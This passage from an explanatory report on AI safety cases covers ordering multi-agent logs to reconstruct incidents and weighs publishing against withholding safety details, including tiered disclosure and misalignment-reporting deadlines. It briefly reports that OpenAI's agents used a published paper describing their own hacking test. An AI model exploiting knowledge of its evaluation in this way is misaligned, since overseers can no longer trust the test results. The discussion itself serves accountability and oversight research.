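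For incidents involving several agents, investigators also need to know the order of events across all the logs. In the hospital's timing error, each agent's log would show correct work. Investigators could find the cause only by lining up the logs and seeing that the rate worker read the strength file before the strength worker changed it. If the agents' clocks differ by more than the time between those two events, investigators can't reconstruct what happened.

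### How much to publish

Outsiders can't check a safety case without its details. For example, they have to trust a company's claim that it has listed every service until someone independent sees the list. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without explaining why. Without a record of the changes, readers can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or backs away from earlier commitments.

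But an attacker could use the same list to decide where to start. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this risk and commercial sensitivity as reasons for withholding some safety information. Agents can also use published details, as OpenAI's agents did with the paper describing their hacking test.

Secrecy is easiest to justify before a flaw is fixed. When OpenAI had its models attack copies of its own systems, the models found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Publishing the details before others had installed a fix would have endangered everyone who used Brotli. Once the fix is in place, the details help other developers more than attackers, although attackers can still use them against anyone who hasn't updated.

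Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart. Disclosure deadlines are one remedy. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the company publishes reports of its models' misbehaviour. According to Fried and Sabin, the limit is six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and security or legal obligations can delay any of them. The deadlines are voluntary and OpenAI decides how to classify each case, so reports of the most serious incidents may take the longest to appear.

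Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure. For the closed test environment, the company could publish the claim, the structure of the argument, the conditions and the number of undeclared services reviewers had found. Evaluators would also see the list of those services and the logs. A short statement can tell the public a lot without helping an attacker. In October, for example, outside evaluators warned that they had not verified all of OpenAI's fixes, according to Diario TI.

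The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the few people who see the details. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a kind of failure its staff tend to overlook could go unnoticed at both companies.
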